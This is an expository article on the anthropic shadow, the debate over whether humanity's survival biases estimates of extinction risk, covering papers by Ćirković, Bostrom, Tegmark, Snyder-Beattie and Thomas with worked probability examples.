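Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and similar disasters largely from how often they happened in Earth's past.
2. Observers exist only where none of these disasters was fatal.
3. A planet with few disasters is more likely to escape a fatal one, so observers tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest.
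4. Estimates based on that past are therefore too low.

The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers.

The paper illustrates the argument with a toy model, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had introduced earlier. In a given period, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eruption happened, given that humans are still here, is:

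P(eruption given survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 50% and humanity's chance of surviving one (Q) is 10%, the chance that survivors find an eruption in their past is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. If P is 1% and Q is still 10%, the ratio is 9.9. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly end humanity.

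Some physicists have worried that a particle collider could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In a well-known 1983 argument, Hut and Rees claimed that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed a different outcome, because vacuum decay would have left no observers.

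The shadow matters less when evidence comes from elsewhere. For instance, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, which are too far away to have prevented anyone on Earth from counting them.

### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept that Earth's survival is unreliable evidence, so for some catastrophes they use evidence from other planets instead. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers on Earth could have detected it if one had. This check doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the light from it.

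For vacuum decay, they use the date when Earth formed. Suppose vacuum decay strikes any region at a constant rate, once every τ billion years on average. The region then survives for t billion years with probability e^(−t/τ). Observers can evolve on a late-forming planet only if its region survives for longer, so if τ is small, almost all observers will live on planets that formed early.

For example, suppose equal numbers of habitable planets formed 5 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang. The early planets produce 55 times as many observers as the late ones if τ is 1, but only 1.5 times as many if τ is 10. The time observers take to evolve doesn't affect these ratios, as long as it follows the same distribution on both groups of planets.

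Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of how often habitable planets formed at different times, Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that such a late date would be surprising if τ, the average time before a catastrophe destroys or sterilizes a planet, were short. They rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion with 99% and below 1.1 billion with 99.9%. If nature also produces the relevant particle collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year. The bounds assume a constant rate of catastrophes, and they say the planet model's assumptions could change the results by about 20%.

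### How long humans have survived

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humanity has survived to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If natural extinction has a constant rate of μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The calculation is the rule of three, with years in place of trials and different confidence levels.

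| Survival record | Annual risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long | Annual risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Humans may have needed a long time to develop the science to study their own past, in which case any such study would find a long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this could distort the limits. If the step to science happens by chance at a constant rate, the distortion is small even if the step is normally extremely slow. The limit of 1 in 87,000 would then rise to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have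 done so unusually fast, and their scientists would find a record of about 1,000 years rather than 200,000.

The exception is a model in which science always takes a fixed time to arise. If it took exactly 200,000 years, every species with scientists would have a record at least that long, and we could learn nothing about the risk from it by this method. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a model implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. It seems overconfident to rule out science arising early through equally rare luck. Some people in Africa also had art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

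The limits also agree with evidence that depends less on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Most species of great ape show no sign of a population collapse around the time of the huge eruption at Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, which suggests that humans did not survive it only by luck.

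These limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They do not cover nuclear war, for example, which nobody faced for almost all of those 200,000 years.

### Survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no need to correct for the shadow. In the paper's main example, a supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation and knows Q. The geological record shows that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far, and life survived them all. Thomas argues that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f.

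Thomas agrees that survivors of a dangerous process tend to see fewer disasters than its true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

For example, suppose that Q is 10% and that Jack, in the 11th generation, finds one eruption in the record. The table compares a P of 1 in 2, as in the toy model, with a P of 1 in 11, the frequency in Jack's record.

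| Event | Probability if P is 1 in 2 | Probability if P is 1 in 11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 39% | 10% | 4 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Life survives and there is one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |
| One eruption, if eruptions were harmless | 0.54% | 39% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

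The odds of 4 to 1 for the higher rate are the anthropic shadow. If P is 1 in 2, survivors typically find about one eruption in 11 generations, which gives the factor of 5.5. But at that rate, life lasts 11 generations only about once in 700 attempts. Thomas compares someone who ignores this to a doctor who sees a negative test and forgets that the patient was almost certain to have the disease before the test.

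Jack's conclusion still depends on what he believed before he saw the record. If he began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, he would favour it by about 14 to 1 afterwards. A record twice as long with the same frequency of eruptions would lead him to favour the lower rate instead, because the evidence for that rate would be about 5,000 to 1.

### The barking dog

The last two rows of the table give the same odds, so Jack can ignore that eruptions might have been fatal. Thomas explains why with a story about a coin. Jacob flips a coin n times to estimate P, its chance of landing heads. Each time his dog Gemma sees heads, she barks with probability 1 − q. The coin lands heads in a fraction f of the flips, and Gemma never barks.

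There were fn heads, and Gemma stayed quiet at each with probability q, so the chance of complete silence was q^(fn). This is the same whatever the coin's bias. To compare two possible biases, p₁ and p₂, Jacob uses Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × [P(fn heads given p₁) / P(fn heads given p₂)] × [q^(fn) / q^(fn)]

The last fraction is 1, so the silence adds no evidence once Jacob has counted the heads. If he had not counted them, the silence would have been evidence that there were few heads. In Jack's case, heads correspond to eruptions and a bark to the end of life on Earth. Life had a 10% chance of surviving the one eruption in his record whether P was 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

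A formula in the 2010 paper leads to the same result. For a planet that has survived k disasters in N periods, Ćirković and colleagues give the probability of each combination of α, the chance of a disaster, and β, the chance that a disaster is fatal. If all values were equally likely beforehand, this probability is proportional to:

α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The part containing α is the same as for an ordinary coin, so two disasters in four periods give an expected α of 50%, with no upward correction. If there have been no disasters, k is zero and the part containing β, (1 − β)^k, is 1 for every β, so the record contains no information about how deadly a disaster would be.

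Thomas takes the same view of events that nobody could survive. If nobody could survive an eruption, Jack knows without looking that there have been none, but he should still think that P is close to zero, just as he would after seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low in both cases, because P cannot be negative.

On this view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to adjust their limits. Their adjustment assumes that humans survived long enough to become observers and uses only the rest of the record as evidence. Counting that early survival as evidence too restores the original formula, even if science takes a fixed time to develop. The simple survival calculation also gives a stricter bound on vacuum decay than the date of Earth's formation does. The region around Earth has lasted 13.7 billion years, so τ is at least about 4.5 billion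 years with 95% confidence, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

### Survivors chosen afterwards

The shadow argument gets some of its appeal from familiar cases of biased samples. Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little about smaller fish from this catch. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone does not determine what she can learn.

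David finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because he chose them for having reached 100. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had reached 100, he would have strong evidence. That result would be 1,024 times as likely if the diet doubles a person's chance of reaching 100 as it would be if the diet has no effect.

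The same distinction applies to ordinary logs. The power transformers that engineers began to monitor in 1980 resemble David's centenarians, because truncation had already removed the ones that failed earlier. But if engineers picked a transformer at random on the day it was installed and have followed it ever since, each year it keeps working is evidence of a low failure rate, even though it would have no later records if it had failed.

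Earth's record follows one planet through its history, but a defender of the anthropic shadow can object that only a surviving planet could have anyone to study it. Jonas Moss raised this objection in the discussion of *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022), an essay that made the cancellation argument before Thomas did. Moss imagined an outsider who draws worlds at random, discards the dead ones and shows you the first living one. You would then be in David's original position. In Jack's case, survival would be no evidence about the rate, and the one eruption would favour the higher rate by 4 to 1. Crisford replied that people come to exist in a very different way, especially if there is only one inhabited world.

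Crisford also gives an example in which ignoring one's own survival leads to a bad decision. You pick one of two guns at random for Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive and have to play again with either gun. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to prefer either. But a player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, and one who always switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Moss accepted that this counted against ignoring survival, but remained uncomfortable with reasoning as if people could have observed their own non-existence.

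### Assumptions about one's own existence

Thomas tests whether Jack's dependence on Earth's survival matters by introducing Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack. There is no risk of extinction on Mars, so Jill would exist even if an eruption had ended life on Earth. She studies Earth's record and knows everything that Jack knows about eruptions. The only relevant difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Thomas argues that, given everything else they know, the probability of each of these facts does not depend on P, so neither is evidence about P. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill.

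The argument also assumes that Jill should match her beliefs to the known chances. If she knew that P was 10%, she should assign a probability of 10% to an eruption before seeing the record. But eruptions affect how many people ever live, and some theories treat that as relevant to the probability she should assign.

Suppose Jacob does not know who he is, and the world contains either 10 people or 100. He is ten times as likely to find out that he is Jacob in the smaller world, so finding this out multiplies the odds of that world by ten. If he had matched his beliefs to the known chances beforehand, he would now assign too high a probability to any event that keeps the population small, such as a fatal eruption. This is a version of the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end sooner than people would otherwise expect.

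One way to avoid this result is to adopt the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for worlds with more people. The two effects then cancel out. Thomas prefers the simpler answer that people should follow the known chances in normal situations and need not worry much about what someone who has no idea who they are ought to believe.

The anthropic shadow can return if there are many inhabited planets. An example in the discussion of *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* (Taylor, 2023) has 100 planets that each go through a cold war. Of these, 99 die if the risk of extinction is high, and 10 die if it is low. Suppose the two levels of risk are equally likely beforehand, and each surviving planet has as many people after the cold war as before it. If you live after the cold war, what you should conclude about the risk depends on how you reason about your own existence.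 The alternative to self-indication is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called a reference class.

| Assumption | Comparison (low risk against high risk) | Odds in favour of low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 90 surviving planets against 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among all observers | 47% of observers live after the war, against 1% | 48 to 1 |
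| Self-sampling among later observers only | 100% against 100% | 1 to 1 |

The shadow argument requires survival to be uninformative, which is the case only under the narrowest reference class. Taylor considers that class an odd choice. Crisford also finds that the argument works only if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in history, and points out that the 2010 paper states neither assumption. Bostrom, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier written that anthropic conclusions should not depend heavily on the choice of reference class. "The same point in history" is also unclear when applied to another planet, because it could mean the same time since the planet formed, since life began or since its inhabitants developed language.
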